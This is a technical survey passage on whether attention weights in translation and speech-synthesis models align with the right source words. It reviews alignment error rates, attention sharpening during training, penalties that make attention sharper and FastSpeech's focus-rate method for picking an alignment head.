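
The usual score is the alignment error rate (AER), which Franz Josef Och and Hermann Ney introduced in 2000. If A is the set of links taken from the attention weights, S the set of sure links, and P the set of sure and possible links together, then

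AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A perfect alignment scores 0, and one with no correct links scores 1, or 100%.

Suppose a model translates the German "ich habe das Buch gelesen" as "I have read the book". An annotator marks five sure links: I–ich, have–habe, read–gelesen, the–das and book–Buch. The annotator also marks have–gelesen and read–habe as possible, because "have read" translates "habe gelesen" as a unit. A head's largest weights link "have" to "gelesen" and "the" to "Buch", and link the other three words correctly. Of its five links, three are sure, one is possible and one is wrong, so the alignment error rate (AER) is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 5) = 30%. Without the possible links it would be 1 − (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 40%. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) shows that when there are no possible links, AER equals 1 minus the F1 score, the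 harmonic mean of precision and recall.

AER depends only on where the largest weight falls, not on how large it is. If a head always puts 0.28 of its weight on the correct source word and 0.18 on each of the other four, its error rate is 0 although its confidence is only 0.28.

Error rates can be compared only within one test set. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, point out that 13,400 of the 17,438 links in a common English-French set are marked only as possible, which favours tools that propose few links. GIZA++, one such tool, learns alignments from statistics on which words occur together in translated sentence pairs. Its error rate was 5.9% on that set but 27.9% on a Romanian-English set with no links marked as possible.

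### Nouns, verbs and attention to other words

Recurrent translation models, which preceded the transformer, process a sentence one word at a time. They typically have a single set of attention weights for each output word, so there are no heads or layers to choose between. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, trained two such models on 4.2 million German-English sentence pairs. In one, each attention step could use the result of the previous step. That model's alignment error rate was 37%, compared with 60% for the simpler model and 31% for GIZA++. It also translated the same sentences better, scoring 27.2 BLEU against 23.9.

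That makes it look as if better alignment means better translation, but the pattern did not hold for every kind of word. To use the whole distribution of attention and not just its peak, Ghader and Monz scored each output word t by

loss(t) = −Σᵢ Al(i, t) log At(i, t)

where At is the attention weight on source word i, and Al divides a total of 1 equally among the source words that annotators linked to t. The loss for verbs was almost twice the loss for nouns. Nouns put 68% of their attention on the aligned source words and numerals 73%, while verbs managed 49%, pronouns 45% and particles such as "off" and "up" 36%. The average over all words was 54%. Annotators had linked verbs to only slightly more source words than nouns, 1.2 against 1.1, so the difference does not come from the human alignments.

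Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. For verbs, the gap between attention and alignment had little relation to prediction accuracy. Much of the attention outside the alignment went to words a translator would also consult: 16% to adverbs and negation, and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects.

Ghader and Monz conclude that attention to these other words is necessary for translating verbs, but their evidence shows only that it does little harm. Nouns may be harder to predict just because there are so many of them, and nobody tested what happens when verbs can attend only to their aligned words. Another 14% of the stray attention for verbs went to punctuation. Even this may be useful context, because a recurrent encoder that reads from left to right can store information about the whole sentence in its vector for the final full stop.

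They also compared the sharpness of attention, measured as entropy, with its agreement with the human alignments. For nouns, attention with low entropy agreed closely with the human alignments, and they suggest using entropy to measure that agreement. For verbs, the concentration of attention had little relation to the quality of predictions. Head confidence averages over all tokens, so it mixes words where sharpness indicates alignment with words where it doesn't.

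### Attention that fits the neighbouring word

Transformers complicate the comparison because each decoder layer has its own cross-attention. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) averaged the weights of all heads within each layer. For German to English, the first three layers had alignment error rates of at least 90%, which, taken at face value, means that half the decoder's layers attend to the wrong words.

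Most of those errors come from matching the attention weights to the wrong output word. At each step, the decoder takes in the word it has just written and predicts the next one. The usual method matches the weights to the predicted word. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, matched them to the word just written. The table compares their error rates with those of Garg and colleagues. The two groups trained different models on similar data and tested them on the same German-English sentences.

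| Decoder layer | AER against the word about to be written (Garg and colleagues) | AER against the word just written (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 80.5% |
| 6 | 56.3% | 81.5% |

The lower layers attend to the source of the word just written, and the upper layers to the source of the word that comes next. The lower layers' task is easier because the decoder already has the word just written. It computes its attention before it has chosen the next word, so if a sentence has two good translations that continue with different source words, the same weights have to serve for both. Chen and colleagues checked this by training small networks to recover words from the decoder's internal vectors. The networks recovered the word just written more than 98% of the time in every layer, but the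 next word at most 83.5% of the time.

Without any change to the models, reading the weights one step later cut the best layer's error rate from 33.3% to 20.9% for German to English, from 27.5% to 17.1% for French to English, and from 36.9% to 28.1% for Chinese to English. GIZA++ was still better on all three, at 18.8%, 7.1% and 19.6%. When Chen and colleagues merged the alignments from models for both directions of translation, the gap shrank to less than 2 points.

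This shift does not affect confidence, because it changes only which output word each row of weights is matched with. A very sharp head in layer 3 could therefore look almost entirely wrong or mostly right, depending on which output word a researcher matches to each row. Such a head is like the neighbour head in the earlier four-head example, except that its attention is useful once the offset is known. Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence, but shifted heads may well score higher than unshifted ones, since attention is less likely to be divided when the output word is already known.

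To choose a layer without human alignments, they trained a second model to translate in the opposite direction, extracted alignments from every layer of both models, and picked the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best. For German and English, this picked layer 3 in both models, which also had the lowest error against the human alignments. The drawback is having to train another model.

### Multiplying weights by the size of what they carry

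Some of the remaining errors come from large weights on tokens that contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, took account of this by measuring the vector that a head actually adds to its output. For a source position with vector x, they compute

f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

where Wⱽ and bⱽ turn x into the value vector and Wᴼ is the head's part of the learned matrix that follows. They then replace the weight α with ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the weighted vector. To score a whole layer, they add up the weighted vectors from all its heads before taking the length, so contributions that point in opposite directions cancel.

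They trained a German-to-English transformer with four heads per layer five times from different random starting points, and averaged the results. In the best layer, using lengths instead of weights reduced the error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% for the word about to be written, and from 29.8% to 25.0% for the word just written. The 25.0% error rate is lower than the 28.4% of fast_align, a popular statistical aligner, but higher than the 21.0% of GIZA++. With eight heads per layer, the error rate for the word just written fell further, from 38.7% to 26.3%. The improvement came mainly from the end-of-sentence symbol, which attracted heavy weights but had short vectors.

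In the four-head model, choosing the right output word lowered the error rate by about 18 points with plain weights, while switching from weights to vector lengths lowered it by 5 or 6.

Kobayashi and colleagues also selected the head with the largest average vector length in each training run. When its attention was compared with the human alignments for the word about to be written, the error rate averaged 87.1%. For the word just written, the error rate was between 23.6% and 25.7% in four of the five runs and 77.5% in the other. A large contribution to the output is therefore no more reliable than sharpness as a sign of alignment, unless it is known which of the two words the head aligns with. Across all heads, larger contributions went with lower error for the word just written (a rank correlation of −0.44) and higher error for the word about to be written (0.56).

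### Why the end of the sentence attracts attention

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, give a reason for the heavy weights on end tokens. They found that transformers systematically make alignment errors by attending to uninformative source tokens, and that the end tokens have value vectors close to zero. The decoder adds the cross-attention output to a vector that represents the translation so far. If a head puts most of its weight on an end token, it adds almost nothing to that vector, and the next word depends mainly on the words already written. For instance, a decoder hardly needs the source sentence to write "of" after "in spite".

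On this account, the weights on end tokens control how much the source sentence matters at each step. They are wrong as alignments, since "of" does not translate a full stop, but they correctly indicate that the model is not using the source much. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention weights largely explain the model's predictions even where they align words badly. This is a problem for using confidence as a test, because a head's attention can be sharpest when the head contributes least.

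Excluding the end-of-sentence symbol, as Voita and colleagues did for their confidence measure, may not be enough. Zenkel and colleagues prevented their transformer from attending to that symbol during both training and use. In the example they plot, its average attention went mainly to the final punctuation mark, which seems to have served the same purpose as the symbol.

Attention to end tokens can also be a mistake. In *Attention Calibration for Transformer in Neural Machine Translation*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2021) show a Chinese sentence about heavy snow that caused deaths and interrupted traffic. After writing "deaths", the model put most of its attention on the end-of-sentence symbol and left out the interrupted traffic. They trained an extra component to find the source tokens whose attention weights mattered most to the translation, then raised those weights. The corrected model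 translated the missing phrase, and the average BLEU score for Chinese-to-English translation rose from 48.24 to 49.00.

They also found that attention weights correlated only weakly with how sensitive the output was to each source position, with a rank correlation of about 0.17 in every layer. This fits poorly with the idea that the weights reflect what the model uses, although they acknowledge that sensitivity is an imperfect measure of importance.

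Lu and colleagues found that diffuse attention needed the most correction. In the last layer of the Chinese-to-English model, the average distance between the old and new weights was 0.0084 for the sharpest attention and 0.0324 for the most diffuse. This difference follows partly from the method, so it supports sharpness as a sign of good attention less strongly than it seems to. The correction multiplies each weight by a factor between 1 and 2.72, which can hardly alter a row in which one weight is already 0.99, even if that weight is on the wrong word.

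### Making attention align

An ordinary decoder can predict a word without good alignment because information can bypass cross-attention. Zenkel and colleagues added a layer without this bypass on top of a trained translation model. The layer has a single attention head and must predict the next word from a weighted mix of source vectors alone. They trained only this layer, using ordinary translations without alignment labels. Its alignment error rate for German to English was 31.5%, compared with 66.5% for the average of all the model's ordinary attention weights.

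The comparison overstates the new layer's advantage, because averaging over all layers mixes weights that fit different words. The best ordinary layer in Garg's and Chen's models had an error rate of about 33% even without the shift. So some layers of an ordinary transformer, though not all, can learn roughly as good an alignment as a layer designed for the purpose.

Zenkel and colleagues then used the known translation to improve the alignment. For each translated word, they adjusted the layer's attention weights in three small steps to make that word more probable. This lowered the error rate to 26.6%, and to 21.2% after merging both directions, about the same as GIZA++ at 21.4%. When they started from random weights instead, the error rate for German to English was 65.9%, and different starting points led to different alignments. Attention weights can help predict the right word without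 being concentrated on its source word, so the optimisation works only if the attention is already roughly right.

Garg and colleagues trained a head to align directly. They picked one head in the second-to-last decoder layer, arbitrarily, and added a term to the training objective:

L = L_translation + λ L_alignment

The second term is the same kind of loss that Ghader and Monz used to compare attention with alignments, with λ set to 0.05. Garg and colleagues took their training labels from either the model's own averaged attention or GIZA++ alignments, so they did not need human labels. They let the head see the whole translation when computing the alignment term, but only the words written so far when computing the translation term.

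With GIZA++ labels, the alignment error rate for German to English fell to 16.0%, below the 18.9% of GIZA++ itself. In a larger model, it fell from 66.8% to 17.5% while translation quality stayed at 33.1 BLEU, so the model had evidently translated just as well when the attention in that layer matched the human alignments poorly. For English to German, the error rate was lowest in the fifth pass through the training data, at 42.7%, and had risen to 66.5% by the end of training. Someone who used alignment to judge how well that model had learned to translate would have stopped training far too early.

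A well-aligned head also doesn't prove that the model relies on alignment. Garg and colleagues supervised only one head so that the model could rely on the other heads instead. They did not test whether removing the supervised head made translation worse.

### Alignment in newer translation and language models

Newer work still finds word alignments inside translation models, but not always in cross-attention. *TransAlign* (2025) aligns words using the encoder of NLLB, a translation model for 200 languages, and tests the alignments by using them to transfer word labels from one language to another. TransAlign scored 80.0 on average, compared with 78.7 for AccAlign, an aligner built on a multilingual sentence encoder, on languages that both systems had seen in training. An NLLB model with 3.3 billion parameters was no better at this than one with 600 million, averaging 78.0 compared with 78.3.

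In most large language models, the source sentence and the translation are parts of one sequence, so self-attention has to link them. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that certain heads in these models map source tokens to their translations. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes other heads that matter for translation but don't align words. These "indicator heads" focus sharply on parts of the prompt such as the word "English" or a colon, and seem to help the model recognise that it should translate, and into which language. Ranking heads by confidence could easily put indicator heads above the heads that link words to their translations.

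Developers who need word alignments from a language model therefore check where its attention falls. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking, uses attention in a Gemma language model to decide how much of the translation it can safely output. To choose the attention heads, its developers had GPT-5-mini align the words in a set of translated sentences. Following Liu and colleagues, they then scored each head by how often its largest weight fell on the aligned word, and kept the best eight for each language pair.

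In a diagnostic test of the attention the system used, 17% of the weight went to source tokens and 81% to other parts of the prompt. A confidence score computed over the whole sequence would mostly measure attention to those other parts, even for heads chosen because they align words well.

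## How attention sharpens with training data, and when it fails to

Translation models usually improve with more training data. If sharp attention is a sign that a model has learned which words matter, attention should sharpen too. Araabi and colleagues compared transformers trained on English-German sets of different sizes, all drawn from the same 4 million WMT sentence pairs. The table shows the entropy of their 48 encoder heads, on the scale from 0 to 1, and their BLEU scores from English to German. The model in the last row was trained with extra penalties on its attention.

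| Sentence pairs | Entropy of sharpest head | Average entropy | Entropy of most diffuse head | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 28.1 |
| 1 million | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 24.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 13.5 |
| 100,000, with penalties | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 16.2 |

In the first three rows, average entropy falls as the data grows and translation improves, so sharpness tracks learning. But the size of the drop in entropy is a poor guide to how much translation improves. Cutting the data from 4 million pairs to 1 million raises average entropy by 0.16 and lowers BLEU by 4.0, while cutting it from 1 million to 100,000 raises entropy by only 0.08 and lowers BLEU by 10.6.

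The heads don't all sharpen with more training data. The most diffuse head gets slightly more diffuse, and the sharpest head of all three models is in the 1-million-pair model. The entropy of the most diffuse heads shows no trend toward zero, although Araabi and colleagues expect that it would ideally approach zero with enough data.

These entropies are for encoder self-attention, which links English words to other English words. The closest evidence on links between the two languages comes from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained English-to-French models on 1 to 30 million sentence pairs and used relevance propagation to divide the credit for each output word among the source words and the French words already written. With more data, the models generally relied more on the source,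 and credit was concentrated on fewer source words at every step of the translation.

This measures contributions to the output, which is closer to what the model uses than attention weights are. But it doesn't show that the largest contributions come from the right words. In a model trained on 1 million pairs, the end-of-sentence symbol contributed far more than any other source token.

### Training a model to have sharp attention

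Araabi and colleagues wanted to give models with little data the focused attention of models with a lot. They added three penalties to the training objective:

L = L_translation + α_peak R_peak + α_sent R_sent + α_dist R_dist

R_peak sums the entropy of each token's attention, so it falls as each token concentrates on fewer positions. R_sent averages a head's attention over all the tokens in the sentence and takes the negative entropy of that average, so it falls as the average gets flatter. In the earlier four-head example, R_peak treats the word head and the full-stop head alike, while R_sent penalises the full-stop head.

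The third penalty makes neighbouring words attend to nearby positions:

R_dist = Σᵢ aᵢᵀ D aᵢ₊₁, with Dₛₜ = |s − t|

Here aᵢ is the list of token i's attention weights. Each term is the expected distance between two positions, one drawn from token i's attention and the other from the next token's. If one token puts all its attention on position 3 and the next puts all its attention on position 4, the term is 1. If both split their attention evenly between positions 3 and 4, it is 0.5, and if both attend only to position 3, it is 0. The penalty is therefore smallest when every token attends to the same single position. It rewards sharpness as well as closeness, which is probably why Araabi and colleagues found that it made R_peak redundant. Their final settings leave out R_peak and use only the other two penalties.

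With these penalties on self-attention in the encoder and decoder, the 100,000-pair model reached an average encoder entropy of 0.18 and a BLEU score of 16.2. Its attention was much sharper than the 4-million-pair model's, but its BLEU score was 11.9 points lower. Sharpness no longer indicates how much a model has learned once the training objective rewards sharp attention.

The penalties improved translation by 2.7 BLEU, but sharper attention may not be the main reason. R_sent alone raised BLEU by 1.7, to 15.2, and it does not directly reward sharp attention. A head can satisfy it fully by spreading each token's attention evenly over the sentence. With R_dist alone, attention collapsed onto a single token of the sentence, which lowered entropy, but BLEU also fell, to 0.7.

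Araabi and colleagues also tested an earlier method that replaces most of the learned attention in the encoder with fixed patterns, such as always attending to the previous word. The entropy of these encoders is close to zero regardless of the amount of data, yet the models' BLEU scores rose from 9.3 with 50,000 pairs to 20.4 with 1 million. Ordinary transformers' scores rose from 6.2 to 24.1. The fixed, sharp patterns helped when there was too little data to learn better ones, but lowered scores when there was enough.

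The penalties helped least in cross-attention. With 100,000 pairs, they raised BLEU from 13.5 to 14.1 when applied there, and to 15.2 when applied to self-attention in either the encoder or the decoder. Araabi and colleagues suspect word order is the reason. When a model translates "I have read the book" into "ich habe das Buch gelesen", a perfectly sharp and correct head attends to source positions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 3. Its distance penalty is 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6, compared with 4 if both languages had the same order. R_dist therefore discourages correct alignment where the word order changes.

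Sharpening can also harm a model whose attention heads are already quite sharp, such as mBART, a large pretrained translation model. When mBART was being adapted to translate Turkish into English, penalising diffuse attention in both its encoder and decoder lowered BLEU from 22.8 to 21.0.

### Word knowledge before attention

Ordinary training rewards a model for writing the right word, regardless of where it attends, yet its attention still moves to the right source word. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) argue that this happens because the model first learns which words translate which, from how often they occur together, and this knowledge then draws attention there.

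They studied recurrent models. The encoder produces a vector hₗ for each source position l, and the decoder has a state sₜ when it is about to write word t. The attention score for position l is sₜᵀ W hₗ, where W is a learned matrix. As in a transformer, softmax turns the scores into weights αₜₗ, which the model uses to compute a weighted sum, cₜ = Σₗ αₜₗ hₗ. It then predicts the next word with

pₜ = N([cₜ, sₜ])

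where N is a small network that gives a probability to every word in the output vocabulary. To measure word knowledge, Snell and colleagues define

βₜₗ = N([hₗ, sₜ]) for the correct word yₜ

β is the probability the model would give the correct word if all its attention went to position l. If hₗ mainly holds information about the source word at that position, β measures how well the model has learned to translate that word as yₜ. Moving attention towards positions with a high β usually makes the correct word more probable, so training tends to move attention there.

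At the start of training, attention is close to uniform, so the model works with an average of all the source words and can't tell their order. Snell and colleagues approximate this stage with a simpler model:

p = softmax((1/L) Σₗ V e(xₗ))

where L is the length of the source sentence, e(xₗ) is a learned vector for the word at position l, and V is a learned matrix. They show that when training starts, the score linking source word i to output word o changes at the rate

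2 (C(i, o) − the average of C(i, o′) over all output words o′)

The count C(i, o) goes up by 1/L each time i and o occur in the same sentence pair. The model first links words that often occur together.

IBM Model 1, a statistical word aligner from 1993, starts from the same counts. It estimates the probability that i translates to o as C(i, o) divided by the sum of C(i, o′) over all output words o′. To align an output word, it takes this probability for each source word in the sentence and rescales the results to sum to 1.

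Suppose the training data pairs "the house" with "das Haus" and "the book" with "das Buch". Attention starts evenly split between the two English words, so each co-occurrence counts as 0.5. "The" occurs with "das" twice and with "Haus" once, so C(the, das) = 1 and C(the, Haus) = 0.5. "House" occurs once with each of "das" and "Haus", so both counts are 0.5. Dividing by each English word's total count gives a probability of 0.25 that "the" translates to "Haus" and 0.5 that "house" does. For the output word "Haus", the weight on "house" rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while the weight for "das" is still split evenly between "the" and "house".

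IBM Model 1 then repeats the count with these weights in place of 1/L. The weight on "house" for "Haus" rises to 0.74, and the weight on "the" for "das" to 0.58. The average largest weight has risen from 0.50 to 0.58 to 0.66. Confidence rises here because the aligner is learning which words translate each other.

To test whether word knowledge can develop without attention, Snell and colleagues trained models with attention fixed at uniform. They then checked whether the position that received the most attention in a normally trained model was among the top 5% of positions by β in the uniform one. For German-to-English talks, this was true in 36% of cases, compared with 7% for random guessing. Using β from the normal model itself raised the figure to 55%. Word knowledge evidently predicts a good part of where attention goes, but far from all of it. The 36% slightly overstates the match, because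 it is the best figure reached at any point in training.

They also tested whether a model could learn attention without word knowledge, using six text classification datasets, where a model predicts a label instead of a translation. They froze everything except the attention layer at its random starting values, so the model could not learn what the words meant. Its attention matched that of a normal model in 8% to 19% of cases, compared with 18% to 65% for word knowledge learned under uniform attention. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Attention Training via Output Relevance* (2020), reports that during normal training on German-to-English image captions, word knowledge came to match the model's final attention sooner than the attention weights did.

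### When attention stays flat

If attention depends on word knowledge, removing the co-occurrence statistics should stop attention from developing. Snell and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which every input contains the same 40 words in a different order, and the output must equal the input. One attention head can do this perfectly. But every sentence pair contains every word, so under uniform attention each pair adds 1/40 to every count. The counts are therefore all equal, the rate above is zero for every pair of words, and the model gains no word knowledge from which to learn where to attend.

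In the 2020 version, 9 of 20 training runs failed to reach 90% accuracy after 200 steps. The other 11 show that a model can sometimes learn to copy without the first step, if its random starting weights are favorable. When the words varied from one input to the next, all 20 runs succeeded. Where attention stays uniform, as the theory predicts for the failed runs, low confidence correctly indicates that the model has not learned which positions correspond.

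A model with more heads is more likely to have at least one starting point from which training succeeds. The same paper combined five failed and five successful starting points into models with several heads. Training failed for 22 of the 31 combinations made only from failed starts, but for only 19 of the 992 that included at least one successful start. This may help explain why Voita, Talbot and colleagues got better results from pruning a trained model than from training one with few heads, since the extra heads give training more chances to find a useful pattern and the model can do without them afterwards.

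Knowing how each word translates is not always enough for a model to learn where to attend. Snell and colleagues trained a model to rearrange 40 words by one fixed shuffle, for example always putting the 17th word first. If the words are varied enough, the model can learn that each word translates to itself as easily as it can when copying them in order. The model always learned to copy within 300 steps but never learned the shuffle, because recurrent models strongly favour attention that moves steadily from left to right. A transformer might learn the shuffle more easily because it encodes positions explicitly.

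Snell and colleagues also construct a case in which the best attention is not sharp. A model chooses among three output words, the first of which is correct. Before the softmax, three source positions give these words the scores (0, 0, 0), (0, −10, 5) and (0, 5, −10). Attending only to the first position gives the correct word a probability of 1/3, and attending only to either of the others gives it less than 0.01. Splitting attention evenly between the second and third positions averages their scores to (0, −2.5, −2.5) and gives the correct word a probability of 0.86. The model needs both positions because each gives a low score to a different wrong word. Snell and colleagues think such cases are rare in real data.

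Another weakness of their account is that information moves between positions. When they trained a classifier for too long with uniform attention, the last position in the sequence predicted the label better than the keyword's own position did. When this happens, a high β no longer identifies the word that matters.

### Why training sharpens attention

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive how each training step changes the attention scores of a single head. For token i and position j, with score sᵢⱼ, the gradient of the loss is

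∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − Σₖ αᵢₖ bᵢₖ), with bᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value vector at position j, and uᵢ is the direction of change in the head's output that increases the loss fastest. A low bᵢⱼ means position j helps. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so scores rise for positions that help more than the weighted average and fall for the rest.

The value vectors change at the same time, by −η Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢ, where η is the learning rate. Each value vector therefore adapts most to the tokens that attend to it most. This makes it more useful to those tokens, which then attend to it even more. Agarwal and colleagues find that attention often settles early while the value vectors keep improving. A model can therefore keep learning while its head confidence stays the same.

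The factor αᵢⱼ also makes sharp attention hard to correct. A position with a weight of 0.001 gets almost no gradient, even if attending to it would help a lot, so a head that has become sharp on the wrong position can stay there for a long time.

Attention can sharpen even when there is no real correspondence to learn. In Agarwal and colleagues' smallest simulation, the inputs were five random vectors with random labels. After about 100 steps, each token had concentrated its attention on a few positions. The head was fitting five arbitrary labels, but its attention map would have looked as if it had learned a real correspondence.

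*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified head. The head has one adjustable score and one adjustable value vector per position, and the loss depends only on the weighted sum of the value vectors. If the head starts with uniform attention and learns a yes-or-no classification, training always ends with all the weight on one position, even though many other solutions, including ones with evenly spread attention, are equally good.

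Attention concentrates on the position whose value vector happened to be most useful at the start, and the ranking of the positions never changes. The result depends on training the scores and the value vectors together. It is also an idealisation, because a real head computes its value vectors from the input and can't adjust each one freely. Still, it shows that softmax attention can become sharp even when the task doesn't require it.

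Other theory supports the link between sharpness and learning. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied a one-layer model that must output the previous token at each position. With 20 or 100 training sequences, the model's attention stayed uniform. At around 300, it suddenly began to attend to the previous token, and the loss dropped sharply. By 800, the pattern was sharp and correct. In the paper's theory, uniform attention is more probable than copying until there is enough data, when copying becomes more probable. Without the softmax, the change was gradual. Entropy would have separated the models that could copy from those that couldn't, but it would not have shown how close a model was to learning.

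### Sharpness at successive points in training

The same sudden change can occur within one training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads to apply a linear map whose rows it can learn separately. When the loss for one row fell to zero, the entropy of two heads fell at about the same time, and those heads had learned the attention pattern for that row. The paper then artificially raised the attention scores of the correct positions. With this change, the model succeeded in under 1,000 steps on a version of the task where it had made almost no progress in 10,000.

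Sharpening heads without guiding which inputs they attend to is less useful. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract data, such as sequences of operations on a stack, and then on other tasks. The models developed a few sharp heads, which accounted for much of the benefit. In one model, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8 and the other three about 3.0, where lower means sharper. Forcing heads in other models to be equally sharp did not give the same benefit.

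In full-size language models, most of the sharpening seems to come very early. *$S^3$* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, measured the average attention entropy of Pythia-1.4B on ten fixed passages, using checkpoints released from throughout the model's training. The entire fall in entropy came in about the first 2% of training steps.

Pythia models keep getting better at predicting text long after that. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, argue that attention is still sharpening, but very slowly. Let g be the scale of a head's scores. As g grows, the head puts nearly all its weight on the top position, except where the top two scores are almost tied. The share of these close calls is proportional to 1/g, and so is the loss they cause. The slope of that loss is proportional to 1/g², so training raises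 g at a rate

dg/dτ ∝ 1/g², which gives g ∝ τ^(1/3)

where τ is training time, weighted by the learning rate. Doubling the scale of the scores therefore takes eight times as much training. In Pythia-12B, the scores of some heads did grow at about this rate late in training, and the loss fell at a matching rate. This is compatible with the flat average in the smaller model, since a slow change in some heads, mostly in close calls, would hardly affect an average over all of them.

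Some heads never sharpen. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) trained three OLMo language models with 275 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Attention entropy generally fell early in training, but in every first-layer head it stayed close to its maximum of 1 throughout.

*Learning Less Is More* (2026) found that language models learn less well when attention in their upper layers specialises before the lower layers have developed useful representations. A head can put at least 90% of its weight on one of 50 positions only if its highest and lowest scores differ by at least ln(49 × 9) ≈ 6.1. Slowing the growth of scores in the upper layers therefore delays when attention there can become sharp.

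The attention of an individual head doesn't rise steadily either. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) picked a head in a finished 160-million-parameter model and traced it back through training. Its average weight on the relevant token was 0.047 at step 512, 0.009 at step 2,000, 0.849 at step 3,000, 0.692 at step 5,000 and 0.934 at the end. The jump between steps 2,000 and 3,000 came as the model's performance on the task recovered from a dip. In a 410-million-parameter model, the weight fell from 0.722 at step 3,000 to 0.336 at the end. Over the same period, the projection the paper used to measure the head's effect grew from 0.246 to 2.105 in size, so the head seems to have had more influence with less than half the attention.

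Translation models can also become less sharp as they learn. Voita, Sennrich and Titov followed their English-to-French model through training on 1 million sentence pairs. At first, the contributions of source words became more concentrated and the model relied less on the source. Then the model began to rely more on the source and draw on more of its words. After about 20,000 batches, it already relied on nearly the same words as it did at the end of training. With 20 million pairs, the contributions slowly became more concentrated again after these changes.

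Changing the training method can also stop the two trends from occurring together. When Voita, Sennrich and Titov replaced 10% of the words in the French training sentences with random ones, the model learned to rely more on the English source but spread that reliance over more words.

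## Choosing an alignment head in speech synthesis

Whether sharp attention is also correct is easier to check in speech synthesis than in translation. Translators reorder words, and annotators disagree about which ones correspond. A speaker reads a text in order, so the correct alignment only moves forward, forming a rough diagonal when sound is plotted against text. Mistakes are also audible, because the voice may skip words when the attention jumps ahead or repeat them when it jumps back.

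Many synthesisers convert text into phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, and then produce a spectrogram, which a separate program turns into audio. A spectrogram is a series of frames, each recording the strength of every frequency at one moment. A phoneme lasts for several frames, so several neighbouring rows of the attention matrix should have their largest weight in the same column.

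### From attention weights to durations

*FastSpeech* (Ren, Qin and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model that generates all the frames of a spectrogram at once. Earlier models generated them one at a time and used attention to track the current position in the text. FastSpeech instead predicts how many frames each phoneme should last, repeats the phoneme's vector that many times, and generates the frames from the resulting sequence.

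To train their model to predict phoneme durations, Ren and colleagues took durations from a "teacher", a slower transformer with 12 cross-attention heads. Only some heads followed the diagonal. To find one that did, the researchers computed each head's focus rate, another name for head confidence, and kept the head with the highest rate. They then set each phoneme's duration to the number of frames whose largest weight fell on it.

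Suppose a head gives these weights for the word "cat", spoken over six frames:

| Frame | k | a | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The largest weights average 0.70, which is the focus rate. Two frames put their largest weight on "k", three on "a" and one on "t", so the durations are 2, 3 and 1. FastSpeech would copy the phoneme vectors in the order k, k, a, a, a, t.

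FastSpeech produced spectrograms about 270 times as fast as its teacher, and listeners rated its speech almost as highly (3.84 out of 5, against 3.88). On 50 difficult sentences, many of them full of digits and file paths, the teacher skipped or repeated words in 17, while FastSpeech did so in none. FastSpeech could avoid these mistakes because Ren and colleagues extracted the durations while feeding the teacher real recordings, in which no words were missing.

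None of this shows that the focus rate picked the best head. Ren and colleagues did not try other heads or compare the durations with true timings, and rough durations may be good enough. *FastPitch* (2020) counted frames in the same way, using several versions of Tacotron 2, an older synthesiser with a single attention matrix and therefore no heads to choose between. The durations differed between versions, but the resulting speech was of similar quality. Listeners did prefer *FastSpeech 2* (2020) to the original FastSpeech, which the paper attributes partly to more accurate durations, but the new system also differed in several other ways.

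### A head stuck on one phoneme

Ren and colleagues introduced the focus rate to measure how close a head's attention is to the diagonal, but a head can score highly while staying in one place, like the full-stop head in the earlier translation example. Suppose a second head puts 0.9 on "k" and 0.05 on each of the other two phonemes in all six frames. Its focus rate is 0.90, so the method would choose it over the head in the table. The durations would be 6, 0 and 0, and FastSpeech would learn to pronounce "cat" as one long "k". A head that put all its weight on "k" would have a focus rate of 1, the maximum. The method therefore works only if none of the teacher's other heads is sharper than its alignment heads.

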